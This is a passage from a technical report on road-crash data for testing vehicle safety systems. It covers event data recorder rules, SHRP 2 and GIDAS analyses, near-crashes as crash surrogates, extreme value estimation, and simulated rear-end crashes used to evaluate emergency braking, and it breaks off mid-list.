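Since 2006, the US standard for recording motion before a crash has been five seconds at two values a second. In 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to study whether that was long enough. Researchers at Virginia Tech examined older crash files and found that the recorder had missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of intersection crashes and 88 per cent of crashes in which a car left the road. They then used naturalistic recordings from SHRP 2 and the earlier 100-Car study to measure how long drivers' actions before a conflict last.

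| Type of event and period measured | Half of the events last at most | Nine in ten last at most |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, up to the closest approach | 4.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Intersection, approach and crossing | 12.6 to 15.1 s | 16.0 to 18.6 s |
| Drifting out of the lane, up to recovery | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |

The ranges for intersections reflect the number of lanes to cross. On this evidence, NHTSA decided in December 2024 to require 20 seconds at ten values a second, starting with vehicles built in September 2027. General Motors objected that eight seconds, which its latest recorders already store, were more than enough. An SAE committee argued that the extra time would almost always show only steady driving. Steady driving is useful to scenario builders, even though it may add little to a crash investigation, because an automated vehicle can respond to a situation well before the last five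 seconds.

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule in force since June 2026, still requires the longer, 20-second recordings but gives carmakers more time to comply. A quarter of each carmaker's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, half from 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

Carmakers and suppliers had argued that the change required more memory and larger capacitors, which supply power if the crash cuts off the battery. An industry association added that some makers might disable their recorders to avoid breaking the rule. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that it did not share this concern, but in 2026 it cited the same concern as a reason for the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minor software work and a little memory. NHTSA estimates the cost at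 $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle.

Crash databases will improve slowly, because cars with older recorders will remain on the road for many years after 2031. Even the new files won't include the gap to the car ahead, the lane or the other road users, and they won't show whether a person or an automated system was driving. The engineering body IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for recording who was driving, but the agency declined because the request was outside the scope of its proposal. Researchers who want to model human drivers from these crashes will have to find out who was in control from another source.

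### The other car's speed in SHRP 2

The SHRP 2 recordings avoid many of these problems, with ten speeds a second and the whole trip before the event. But when the recording car is the one behind, the speed of the car in front is missing, and someone has to derive it from the gap:

speed of the lead car = speed of the following car + rate at which the gap grows.

Wu and colleagues calculated the lead car's speed in 37 crashes, using the gap that Victor and colleagues had estimated from the forward video. They describe the quality of the result as limited because the video has low resolution.

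As with aerial recordings, small position errors cause large speed errors over short intervals. If the gap measured from the video is half a metre too long at one moment and half a metre too short a tenth of a second later, the lead car appears to travel 10 m/s more slowly than it did. Averaging over a longer period reduces the error but makes it harder to tell when the lead car began to brake, which largely determines how much time the driver behind had to react.

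### How lead cars moved before the impact

This difficulty disappears if the car with the recorder is the one struck from behind, because its own speed is then the lead car's speed. Wu and colleagues gathered such recordings for their 2023 study to test the common assumption that a lead car brakes or accelerates at one constant rate before a crash. They used 49 crashes from CISS, where the EDR stored at least five values a second, and 83 from SHRP 2. They also included 82 SHRP 2 near-crashes in which the lead car moved much as one had in one of the crashes, reasoning that the same braking can end in either, depending on how quickly the driver behind responds.

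The researchers cut off the last 0.3 seconds before each impact to exclude the jolt of the collision, and they dropped events with less than three seconds of data or with a fitted acceleration beyond 1 g. These rules removed 43 of the 106 minor SHRP 2 crashes.

The model describes the lead car's speed over the last five seconds with up to three straight lines, each of which stands for a constant acceleration. The fitting works in three steps:

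1. Software fits the recorded speeds with one, two, three and four connected lines. Values close to the impact count for more: a speed 0.3 seconds before it has 3.6 times the weight of one five seconds before.
2. The software picks the best of the four versions, with a penalty for each extra line, so that it does not add lines merely to follow noise.
3. The model keeps the lines nearest the impact. If the car ended at a steady speed, which includes standing still, it keeps that final stretch and up to two before it. Otherwise it keeps two at most.

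Six numbers then describe a lead car's motion: its final speed, two accelerations and three durations. In 298 of 303 events, the fitted lines accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in speed.

An invented case shows the difference from a constant rate. A lead car at 14 m/s slows gently at 1 m/s² for two seconds, brakes at 6 m/s² for two more and stands still for one second before the car behind hits it. An expert who knew only the starting speed and that the car had stopped by the time of the impact might assume an even deceleration of 2.8 m/s² over the five seconds. The two versions differ in how much warning the driver behind receives. If that driver keeps to 14 m/s, the following holds two seconds into the event:

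| | Lead car's speed | Closing speed | Gap lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three straight lines | 12.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m |
| Constant deceleration | 8.4 m/s | 5.6 m/s | 5.6 m |

If the lead car is assumed to brake at a constant rate, the conflict is visible early, and a simulated safety system could respond sooner than it could have in the real event. This would make the system look better than it is. The error could also go the other way, for instance if the real lead car braked hard at first and only gently afterwards.

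The shares below show how common such patterns are in the recordings. They are weighted to correct for the different mix of crashes in CISS and SHRP 2.

| Lead car's motion in the last five seconds | Share |
|---|---|
| Stood still throughout | 25.5% |
| Kept one constant acceleration or deceleration until the impact | 10.5% |
| Accelerated or slowed at one rate, then kept a steady speed or stood still | 10.2% |
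| Braked hard, then more gently | 15.7% |
| Was speeding up in the last phase, more strongly than before | 4.6% |
| Shifted towards braking, with no steady phase before the impact | 13.3% |
| Shifted towards braking, then kept a steady speed or stood still | 20.2% |

A single constant rate of speed change, counted as zero for the cars that stood still, fits only 36 per cent of the cases. Wu and colleagues note that many lead cars did not brake hard, and that some had kept a steady speed or stood still for up to five seconds before the crash. A scenario set in which every lead car brakes sharply would therefore leave out many crashes, including those in which a car runs into a stopped vehicle.

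These shares mostly describe mild crashes. Minor SHRP 2 crashes make up fewer than half of the 132 crashes but carry about 82 per cent of the weight. Lead cars may behave differently in fatal crashes. In the severe SHRP 2 crashes, the lead car was travelling at no more than 7.9 m/s just before the impact, whereas in CISS its speed was as high as 30.4 m/s. The study has only 69 severe crashes, too few to divide by road type or speed.

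The model also changes acceleration instantly at each join between two lines, while real brakes take a moment to build up force, so a simulated sensor would detect the change slightly too early. The six numbers don't describe the road, the signals or why the lead car slowed.

A crash analyst can use the model instead of assuming a single speed profile for the lead car. If the lead car's speed at impact is known, the analyst can draw many profiles that end at that speed, in the proportions found in the recordings, and discard those that contradict the evidence from the scene. Simulating the safety system against each remaining profile then gives a range of outcomes. If the system prevents the crash in only some simulations, the evidence cannot settle whether it would have prevented the real one, an uncertainty that a single assumed profile would hide.

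## Estimating how often rare and severe events happen

In the lead-car model by Wu and colleagues, minor crashes carry about 82 per cent of the weight. Such weights depend on how often mild and severe crashes happen, and an error in them affects every result calculated from the scenario set. Neither source alone is enough to estimate these frequencies, because crash files lack exposure data and naturalistic studies contain few severe events.

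### Police data and SHRP 2 on one scale

Ali and colleagues compared US police data from 2010 to 2019 with the SHRP 2 recordings. From the police data they kept only light passenger vehicles of model year 1997 or later, to match the cars in SHRP 2, and they excluded parked, stolen and emergency vehicles. They weighted the SHRP 2 figures to match the national mix of drivers. The last column shows the share of each group that involved a turn at an intersection.

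| | Number | Miles driven | Rate as published | Rate per million miles | Turns at intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | 293,572 | 26.0 trillion | 1.13 per 100 million miles | 0.0113 | 13.3% |
| Vehicles in non-fatal reported crashes | 84.6 million | 26.0 trillion | 325 per 100 million miles | 3.25 | 27.3% |
| SHRP 2 crashes | 1,720 | 36.5 million | 47 per million miles | 47 | 19.4% |
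| SHRP 2 near-crashes | 6,982 | 36.5 million | 191 per million miles | 191 | 12.7% |

The national figures count vehicles, while the SHRP 2 figures count events. A collision between two eligible cars adds two to the national total, so treating 325 vehicles as 325 crashes overstates the number of crashes. The difference matters less when comparing rates per mile, because the SHRP 2 mileage covers only the participants' cars, and a crash normally involves just one of them.

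The SHRP 2 mileage, over which less than one death would be expected, is also too small to expect even one vehicle in a fatal crash:

expected vehicles in fatal crashes = 36.5 million × 1.13 ÷ 100 million = 0.41.

SHRP 2 recorded no fatal crashes, according to IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* (2015). This does not show that the participants drove more safely than the rest of the country. If they had driven exactly like everyone else, the expected number would have been 0.41, and the chance of recording none would have been about two in three. A study would need about 8.8 billion miles, roughly 240 times as many as SHRP 2, to expect 100 vehicles in fatal crashes.

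Estimating severe events by scaling down counts of mild ones can be wrong because the mix of situations changes with severity. Turns account for more than a quarter of the vehicles in non-fatal crashes but only about an eighth of those in fatal crashes. There are 593 turning vehicles in non-fatal crashes for each one in a fatal crash, compared with 242 for all other situations. An analyst who assumed that turns had the same share of fatal crashes as of non-fatal ones would estimate about twice the true number of turning vehicles in fatal crashes. Other features change too. Motorcycles and heavy vehicles are the other party much more often in fatal crashes, and a larger share of SHRP 2 crashes involve only one vehicle.

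Turns make up 12.7 per cent of near-crashes, close to their share of fatal crashes, but the similarity may be a coincidence. Ali and colleagues warn that the groups do not match exactly, because police officers and video reviewers define similar variables differently.

### Mild crashes missing from police files

Many mild crashes never reach the police files. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, give NHTSA's latest estimate of how many:

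| Outcome | Crashes in police reports | Crashes not in police reports | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 4.39 million | 6.50 million | 59.7% |
| Injury | 2.22 million | 1.04 million | 31.9% |
| Death | 33,621 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 6.65 million | 7.55 million | 53.2% |

Injuries or deaths occur in 34 per cent of police-reported crashes but only 23 per cent of all crashes. A scenario set with the same proportions as the police reports would therefore contain too many of these crashes, even before anyone selected the severe ones for closer study.

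Some crashes are missing from crash data because the drivers did not call the police, and others because the police did not file a report. Most states require police to file one only above a certain amount of damage. That threshold is $300 in Arizona and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, while Pennsylvania instead requires a report when a vehicle needs towing. A crash with the same damage can therefore be recorded in one state and not in another.

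The share of crashes missing from police data is uncertain. Blincoe and colleagues took their rates from an earlier NHTSA study, which combined a telephone survey from 2009 and 2010 with other sources, including insurance records. The survey covered 2,299 crashes, of which 697 were unreported, or about 30 per cent of all crashes after weighting. The final estimate of underreporting is higher, partly because insurers had recorded many more damage claims than the survey implied. In the survey, 64 per cent of vehicles damaged without injury to their occupants appeared in a police report, while the final estimate is 40 per cent. Each damage-only case in the police data therefore represents about 1.6 or 2.5 real ones, depending on the figure used. Running an analysis with both values would show whether the choice affects the result.

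In-depth studies miss even more of the mild crashes. The entry rules of CISS and GIDAS exclude many of them, and Wu points out that mild crashes are also less likely to be reported or investigated. An analyst who corrects only for the entry rules will still undercount them.

#### Supplying the missing exposure

Ali and colleagues estimated the national mileage themselves because they could not limit the official figures to light vehicles of model year 1997 or later. For each year, they multiplied the number of registered vehicles of each age by the average distance that vehicles of that age travel, and added up the results. Any error in this total affects the crash rates directly, so if the true mileage were 10 per cent higher than estimated, every national rate in the comparison would be 10 per cent too high.

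Mileage also doesn't show how often drivers were in a particular situation. Nobody counts left and right turns across the US, so the risk of a crash per turn cannot be calculated from the national files. The search of SHRP 2 described earlier found over 2.1 million turns and about 320 crashes that matched the scenario, or roughly one crash for every 6,500 turns. This rate is approximate because in some of the crashes another vehicle was turning, and many of the crashes were very mild.

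### Severe crashes missing from SHRP 2

Virginia Tech sorts crashes into four levels of severity. McClafferty and Walker (2024) summarise these levels in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*. The IIHS article gives the share of each level among the first 1,465 SHRP 2 crashes.

| Level | What qualifies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | An injury, airbag deployment, rollover, towing or a speed change above 20 mph | 7% |
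| Police-reportable | Damage of about $1,500 or more, or a strong impact | 10% |
| Minor | Contact with little or no damage, and most departures from the road | 41% |
| Low-risk tyre strike | For example, clipping a kerb in a tight turn | 42% |

Minor contacts explain much of the gap between the 47 crashes per million miles in SHRP 2 and the 3.25 vehicles per million miles in reported crashes nationally. A rough check shows that under-reporting explains much of the rest. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 55.4 per cent of damaged vehicles do not appear in police reports, so the true national rate is about 325 ÷ 0.446 = 729 vehicles per 100 million miles. At that rate, the 34.5 million miles that SHRP 2 recorded would include about 250 vehicles in crashes. Kidd and McCartt (2015), in *The relevance of crash type and severity when estimating crash risk*, counted 248 SHRP 2 crashes in the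 two most severe levels. The agreement is partly luck, since those levels do not match the national definitions and later counts of SHRP 2 crashes are higher, but the two sources are at least compatible.

Kidd and McCartt also found that the types of crash varied with severity. Rear-end collisions made up 48 per cent of severe crashes, 12 per cent of minor ones and none of the tyre strikes. Departures from the road made up 64 per cent of minor crashes and 13 per cent of severe ones. Test scenarios sampled from all SHRP 2 crashes would therefore represent severe crashes poorly, with too many cars drifting over a kerb and too few running into the car in front.

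Estimates of what makes driving dangerous can also depend strongly on which events are included. In Kidd and McCartt's analysis, talking on a phone had no clear effect on the odds of any crash. When they left out tyre strikes, the odds were about twice as high as when drivers were only driving. Victor and colleagues, who used only rear-end crashes and near-crashes from the same study, found that phone calls reduced the odds to a tenth. The two analyses also used different comparison groups, so the choice of events may not explain all of the difference between their results.

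SHRP 2's drivers were volunteers at six sites, and the most dangerous drivers may have been less likely to sign up. Weighting can correct for features such as age and sex but not for volunteers' greater willingness to be filmed. The recordings date from 2010 to 2013, when few cars had automatic emergency braking, so rates of near-crashes and rear-end crashes may differ in today's traffic.

### Near-crashes as a stand-in for crashes

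The 100-Car study recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Because crashes are so few, researchers often pool them with near-crashes. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used the 100-Car data to test whether this is justified. Its two conditions were that near-crashes should have the same or similar causes as crashes, and that the two should become more or less frequent together as circumstances change.

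The evidence on frequency was fairly strong. For each additional near-crash a driver had, the expected number of crashes rose by 23 per cent. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes did not differ significantly by sex, age group, lighting or weather, but it did differ by traffic density, road shape and surface condition. A near-crash on a wet bend may therefore represent a different number of crashes from one on a dry, straight road.

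Causes are harder to compare, so Guo and colleagues looked at the factors present in each event. Every factor found in crashes also occurred in near-crashes, and the average number of factors per event was about the same (2.0 and 2.1). They then estimated the risk of various factors from crashes alone and from both kinds of event together. The pooled estimates were always more precise and always lower. To see how pooling can lower an estimate, suppose drivers were using a phone in 30 per cent of 70 crashes, 20 per cent of 760 near-crashes and 10 per cent of ordinary driving. Phone use would then be three times as common in crashes as in ordinary driving, but only about twice as common in the pooled events, most of which are near-crashes.

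- From crashes alone, the odds ratio is (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 3.9.
- From all 830 events, phones were in use in 173, or 20.8 per cent, and the odds ratio is 2.4.

When crashes and near-crashes are pooled, the near-crashes largely determine the estimate because there are far more of them. Guo and colleagues concluded that pooled estimates are conservative, meaning that a factor that looks dangerous in the pooled data is at least that dangerous in crashes. This held for the factors in their study but may not hold elsewhere. If a factor were more common in near-crashes than in crashes, pooling would exaggerate its crash risk.

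Drivers reacted in 95 per cent of near-crashes but only 66 per cent of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues did not regard this difference as an obstacle to studying risk factors, since a driver's reaction is not itself a risk factor. It matters much more to scenario builders, because a simulated baseline needs to include drivers who never brake. Emergency braking can help these drivers most, and near-crashes include almost none of them.

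#### Knipling's objection

In *The Heterogeneity Principle*, Knipling and af Wåhlberg reject pooling. They trace it to H. W. Heinrich, an industrial safety engineer who wrote in 1941 that accidents with and without injuries have mostly the same causes. They argue that this is untrue of traffic, because crashes differ by type and severity.

They use the 100-Car data to compare the types of events. Single-vehicle events made up 54 per cent of the crashes but only 8 per cent of the near-crashes. The frequencies of conflict types had a correlation of 0.44 between crashes and near-crashes, and 0.96 between near-crashes and milder incidents. They also argue that the mix of near-crashes partly reflects the researchers' choices, since a lower braking threshold adds more braking events. The mix matters because different types of crash have different causes. In a national study of crash causes, the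 reasons for single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes had a correlation of −0.35.

Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite an estimate that drowsiness is more common in more severe crashes, affecting 3 per cent of drivers in crashes without injury, 8 per cent in injury crashes and 15 per cent in fatal ones. An Australian study found extreme or illegal behaviour in 66 per cent of fatal car crashes and 18 per cent of non-fatal ones. NHTSA estimated that the 22 per cent of crashes that injured or killed people in 2010 accounted for 91 per cent of the total harm.

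If single-vehicle events are too rare among the near-crashes, an analyst can study each type separately or weight the types to match national crash data. Someone who builds only rear-end scenarios doesn't have this problem. But weighting can't add behaviour that is missing from every near-crash of a given type, such as a driver never seeing the car ahead. The difference in drowsiness between mild and fatal crashes suggests that such behaviour matters more as severity rises.

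#### Rating the severity of near-crashes

Supporters of using near-crashes have responded by separating serious cases from mild ones. Severity is difficult to judge because a near-crash causes no damage or injury to measure, and a frightened driver may brake much harder than necessary. McClafferty and Walker therefore developed a four-level scale based mainly on relative speed, TTC and the type of conflict. Reviewers can raise the level if the other party is vulnerable, such as a cyclist. Guidance and training made their ratings more consistent.

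The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rates 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes and compares them with crashes and ordinary driving. It concludes that near-crashes are useful for studying events of moderate and high severity, but that their value for extreme crashes still needs to improve. This only partly answers Knipling and af Wåhlberg, who are most concerned with extreme crashes. SHRP 2 could not show whether near-crashes are useful for studying fatal crashes, because it has none for comparison. Near-crashes are therefore reasonable evidence of how often moderate conflicts happen, and they can be used to create artificial crashes, but their number alone does not reliably indicate the number of deaths.

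### Extrapolating from conflicts to crashes

Extreme value theory is a statistical method for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any on record. Hydrologists and meteorologists have long used it, and Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it in 2006 to right-angle crashes at urban intersections, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) recounts. The method estimates crash frequency from how quickly conflicts become rarer as they become more dangerous, so it needs no crash records and doesn't assume a fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes.

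With TTC as the measure of danger, the procedure has four steps:

1. The analyst reverses the sign of every TTC, so that a higher value means more danger and a value of zero or above means a crash.
2. The analyst keeps only the extreme values. These are either the worst value in each equal block of time (*block maxima*) or all values beyond a threshold (*peaks over threshold*).
3. Software fits a curve to them, known as the generalised extreme value distribution for block maxima and the generalised Pareto distribution for peaks over threshold.
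4. The analyst reads off the probability that the curve gives to values of zero or above, and scales it up to a longer period.

With block maxima, the probability of a crash in one block is 1 − G(0), where G(0) is the fitted probability that the worst value in a block stays below zero. With peaks over threshold, the formulas are

chance that a conflict becomes a crash = (1 + ξ × u ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

expected crashes = conflicts recorded × (T ÷ t) × chance that a conflict becomes a crash.

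Here u is the TTC threshold in seconds, t is the amount of time recorded and T is the period of interest. The fitted parameters are σ, which describes how widely conflicts spread beyond the threshold, and ξ, which describes how quickly the tail of the distribution falls off.

Suppose a camera films a junction for 100 hours and records 20 conflicts with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3 seconds. The expected number of crashes in a year (8,760 hours) then depends heavily on ξ:

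| ξ | Chance that a conflict becomes a crash | Expected crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 11.8 |
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 1.7 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). At ξ = −0.2 the curve ends exactly at the point of collision, so the estimated probability of a crash is zero. The standard error of ξ is about 0.2 with only 20 conflicts, which is too few to distinguish between these three cases. Raising the TTC threshold would supply more conflicts and narrow the range, but the curve would then depend more on ordinary driving.

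The method also rests on several assumptions:

- *Smoothness.* The process must be smooth enough for the curve to continue beyond the recorded values. In road traffic, this means that a crash is a slightly worse near-crash and not an event of a different kind, which is the point that Knipling and af Wåhlberg dispute.
- *Complete recording.* The data must include every conflict beyond the threshold. SHRP 2 near-crashes do not meet this condition, because triggers select them.
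- *Typical conditions.* The recorded hours must resemble the period of interest. A hundred dry daylight hours would not predict a year that includes winter nights, unless the model allows for such differences.
- *Accurate measurement.* Tracking errors must be small, since a few false TTC values near zero can change the shape of the tail.

#### A variant based on missed conflicts

Tarko (2022), in *Estimating the Conflict-Crash Relationship*, starts from conflicts that a driver or a machine causes by an error of perception, and uses a different curve, the Lomax distribution. In this version the chance that a conflict becomes a crash is 2^(−k), where k is larger if conflicts quickly become rarer as they get more severe. Estimates for rear-end conflicts in SHRP 2 compare two ways of fitting k, least squares and maximum likelihood:

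| Drivers | Conflicts | Expected crashes, least squares | Expected crashes, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 45–64 | 47 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| Men aged 45–64 | 56 | 0.059 | 0.070 |
| Men aged 16–24 | 52 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The three groups had similar numbers of conflicts, but the young men's expected number of crashes was more than 15 times the women's. However, every estimate is below one crash, so the groups' recorded crashes could hardly confirm or refute this difference.

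#### Checks against recorded events

The 100-Car study allows a more direct test because it contains both crashes and near-crashes. If crashes are the extreme end of the same process, the distribution of near-crashes should extend smoothly to them. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014) checks this with two methods based on extreme value statistics. Both revealed a severe discrepancy between crashes and near-crashes in which the participant's car struck, or almost struck, the vehicle ahead. One reason may be that, in the counts by Guo and colleagues, every driver in a near-crash of this type reacted, while most drivers in the crashes did not. A curve fitted to drivers who braked late cannot be expected to predict how often drivers fail to brake at all.

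Newer studies have much better measurements but fewer crashes to check their estimates against. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies an extreme value model to sensor recordings from Waymo's automated vehicles. The researchers had no crash records for the area, so they could only compare predicted and observed numbers of near misses at six sites, for times to collision from 0.2 to 0.9 seconds. The estimates were often reasonable, but the model predicted too few of the milder near misses, and some observed counts fell outside its confidence intervals. Errors within the range of the data are a reason for caution, because estimating collisions requires extrapolating beyond that range, below 0.2 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a later extension to whole road corridors, which adds near misses between vehicles and roadside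 structures.

Extreme value theory particularly interests makers of automated vehicles because it could provide evidence of safety without billions of test miles. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) examines how precise the method's estimates are, using a field test of 250,000 km (about 155,000 miles). At the national rate, a car would average about 0.5 police-reported crashes over that distance, too few to confirm a prediction of how often such crashes happen.

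Even a correct estimate would give only the number of collisions, not their severity, because a TTC of zero marks any contact, from a scraped bumper to a fatal crash. To estimate injuries, a safety impact study also needs the speeds at which the predicted collisions would happen.

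## Generating crashes from driving in which none occurred

Extrapolation gives a number of collisions but not their impact speeds. Engineers can obtain the speeds by simulating collisions based on recordings in which nobody crashed. They can either alter a recorded event so that it ends in a crash, or fit models of driver behaviour to ordinary traffic and run a simulation of many cars until a crash occurs. A company that wants to launch a safety system in a country without a crash database like GIDAS could use either method, provided that the artificial crashes resemble real ones.

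### Removing the driver's evasive action

In a rear-end near-crash, the driver behind usually brakes just in time. To turn such an event into a crash, the engineer takes three steps:

1. Find the moment when the driver began to react.
2. Delete the following car's motion from that moment on, and keep the lead car's motion as recorded.
3. Let the following car continue at constant speed until it hits the lead car or the recording ends.

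Suppose two cars travel at 15 m/s, 20 m apart. The lead car slows at 4 m/s² for two seconds and then keeps a steady 7 m/s. If the driver behind does not react, the gap shrinks by 8 m while the lead car is slowing, and the remaining 12 m closes in another 1.5 seconds. The impact speed (the difference between the cars' speeds) is 8 m/s, or 29 km/h.

The result depends on where the engineer cuts the recording. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg, discusses this difficulty. If the cut comes too early, the altered event has little connection with the real one, and if it comes too late, some of the real driver's braking remains. If the driver in the example had already braked at 3 m/s² for half a second before the cut, the car would continue at 13.5 m/s and the impact speed would fall to 6.5 m/s.

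A driver who never reacts, perhaps because they are asleep, is close to the worst case, since very few drivers accelerate into a crash. The engineer can also let the driver react late, which requires a model of how late and how hard drivers brake.

### 509 artificial crashes and 134 real ones

Olleja and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest version, in which the driver never reacts. They generated rear-end crashes from ordinary motorway traffic in highD and from near-crashes in SHRP 2. They then compared the generated crashes with 134 rear-end crashes on German motorways from the Pre-Crash Matrix, the reconstructed part of GIDAS.

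The study used events from highD in which the lead car braked at 2 m/s² or more while another car followed within five seconds. In 361 of these events, the recording ended before the following car could reach the lead car, because the drone filmed only about 420 m of road. That left 378 crashes. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the lead car slows at 2 m/s² for two seconds. The following car, still at 30 m/s, needs 8.5 seconds and 255 m to hit it, so the crash fits in the frame only if the braking begins while the following car is in the first 165 m. The short frame therefore probably removed the mildest events most often.

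The SHRP 2 sample began with 211 near-crashes. Olleja and colleagues dropped 21 without complete motion data, 17 that did not become crashes even when the following driver did not react, and 42 in which the lead car braked more than once. The remaining 131 came from all types of road. For both sources, they fixed the following car's speed when the lead car's deceleration reached 1 m/s², whether or not the driver behind had begun to brake.

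| | GIDAS | SHRP 2 | highD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source events | Injury crashes on German motorways | Near-crashes on US roads of all types | Ordinary traffic on German motorways |
| Crashes | 134 | 131 | 378 |
| Following driver | As reconstructed | Never reacts | Never reacts |
| Impact speed | Highest | Much lower | Much lower |
| Initial speed difference of at most 10 km/h | 13% | 75% | 89% |
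| Time from lead car's braking to impact | Similar to SHRP 2 | Similar to GIDAS | Very different from both |

The artificial crashes had much lower impact speeds than the real ones, even though their drivers never braked and many of the real drivers did. Removing the driver's reaction gives roughly the hardest impact a situation allows, so the situations behind the artificial crashes must have been milder. Olleja and colleagues also looked at 46 GIDAS crashes in which the lead car braked and the driver behind did not. Their impact speeds were similar to those of the 134 real crashes, so the real drivers' braking does not explain the gap.

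#### Catch-up crashes

The initial speed difference explains much more. In highD and SHRP 2, most pairs of cars had nearly the same speed when the lead car began to brake. In the thesis, Olleja estimates that more than half of the GIDAS cases were *catch-up crashes*, in which a car runs into another that is already much slower or stationary. If a driver at 130 km/h fails to notice a lorry at 80 km/h, the impact speed is 50 km/h whatever the original distance. In the highD-like example, where the lead car slows by only 4 m/s, the impact speed is 14 km/h.

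The method could hardly produce catch-up crashes, because it selected events in which the lead car braked. Dropping that rule would not have helped much, since cars in dense traffic travel at similar speeds. Speeds differ more at the tail of a traffic jam, but a drone would have to be filming there when a fast car arrived.

Crashes generated from SHRP 2 near-crashes matched the real ones better on timing. The time from the start of the lead car's braking to the impact was about as short. But this comparison covers only the 60 GIDAS crashes (45 per cent of the total) in which the lead car braked at 1 m/s² or more. The near-crashes included few examples of the other kind of motorway crash, in which the lead car braked less or not at all.

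#### Results for two emergency braking systems

Olleja and colleagues then gave the following car one of two emergency braking systems. The *reference system* brakes just before braking could no longer prevent the crash. It can decelerate at up to 10 m/s² and takes 0.08 seconds to start. The *comfort-based system* delays braking beyond that point for as long as the driver could still steer around the lead car with a sideways acceleration of at most 5 m/s². The delay is meant to avoid annoying drivers who are about to overtake, but the system brakes too late if the driver does not steer.

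| | GIDAS | SHRP 2 | highD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes without a system | 134 | 131 | 378 |
| Crashes remaining, reference system | 22 (16%) | 12 (9%) | 11 (3%) |
| Crashes remaining, comfort-based system | 34 (25%) | 19.9 (15%) | 41 (11%) |
| False activations, reference system | – | 28 | 4 |
| False activations, comfort-based system | – | 24.8 | 4 |

The 2022 article is ambiguous about whether the figures for the comfort-based system count remaining or avoided crashes. They fit the thesis only if they count remaining crashes, because Olleja reports there that both systems avoided more of the artificial crashes than of the real ones.

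The fractions arise because the SHRP 2 data did not include how far the two cars overlapped sideways, which determines how far a driver has to steer. The researchers ran each SHRP 2 crash with every overlap found in highD and weighted the results by how common each overlap was. If the real overlaps were smaller, the comfort-based system would wait longer and prevent fewer crashes than the table shows.

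The reference system avoided 91 per cent of the crashes in SHRP 2 and 84 per cent of those in GIDAS. Olleja and colleagues call the shares of avoided crashes similar for the two datasets, but the share that remains is almost twice as high in GIDAS, at 16 per cent against 9, and the real crashes that remain are also more severe. An analyst with only highD would expect 3 per cent of crashes to remain.

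SHRP 2 is more useful for comparing the two systems. The comfort-based system left 1.7 times as many crashes as the reference system in SHRP 2 and 1.5 times as many in GIDAS, but 3.7 times as many in highD. These ratios depend on small counts, such as the 12 crashes remaining in SHRP 2, so the close agreement between SHRP 2 and GIDAS may be partly luck.

To count false activations, the researchers ran both systems on the original events, in which the real driver had avoided a crash. All four activations in highD happened in traffic jams at less than 3 m/s. In SHRP 2, the reference system braked in 28 of 131 events, including 7 of the 42 in which at least one car reached 60 km/h. The comfort-based system reduced these figures to 24.8 and 5.9, a smaller reduction than the researchers had expected. They counted every activation as false, although a driver in a near-crash may well have wanted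 the help. The SHRP 2 figures therefore compare the systems in tense situations and do not measure how often either would annoy a driver in ordinary traffic.

#### The injury threshold and the unmatched samples

Olleja and colleagues concluded that a few tens of hours of everyday driving are not suitable for estimating how many crashes or injuries a system prevents. They think near-crashes, if used with great care, might complement crash data when comparing systems, but they still prefer databases of real crashes.

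They acknowledge that GIDAS includes a crash only if at least one person may have been injured, while the artificial crashes had no such threshold. If GIDAS included damage-only crashes, the artificial crashes might resemble its milder cases. The injury rule also favours crashes with a large speed difference, which probably explains part of the gap in initial speeds. The study shows that the artificial crashes differ from injury crashes on motorways, but not how far they differ from all rear-end crashes.

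The samples also differed in country and type of road. highD matches the GIDAS sample well, since both cover German motorways, but few of the SHRP 2 near-crashes happened on motorways. The researchers therefore could not tell whether a difference between SHRP 2 and GIDAS came from the kind of data, the country or the type of road. Their simulations gave every car the same brakes and ignored wet or icy roads.

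They suggest weighting the artificial crashes by scenario type to match a more representative database. This would help only to a limited extent. About 33 of the 131 SHRP 2 crashes began with a speed difference above 10 km/h. To match GIDAS, these 33 would have to carry 87 per cent of the weight, leaving the weighted sample about as precise as 43 equally weighted crashes.

### A driver who looks away

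Assuming that the driver never reacts is also unrealistic for most crashes. In *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2024) instead used a *crash-causation model*, which simulates why drivers fail to brake in time. They started from 103 reconstructed rear-end crashes in GIDAS rather than from near-crashes, but took most of the driver behaviour from SHRP 2. This tests whether behaviour recorded in a naturalistic study leads to realistic crashes when the dangerous situations come from real crashes.

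After removing the following driver's evasive action, they simulated four causes:

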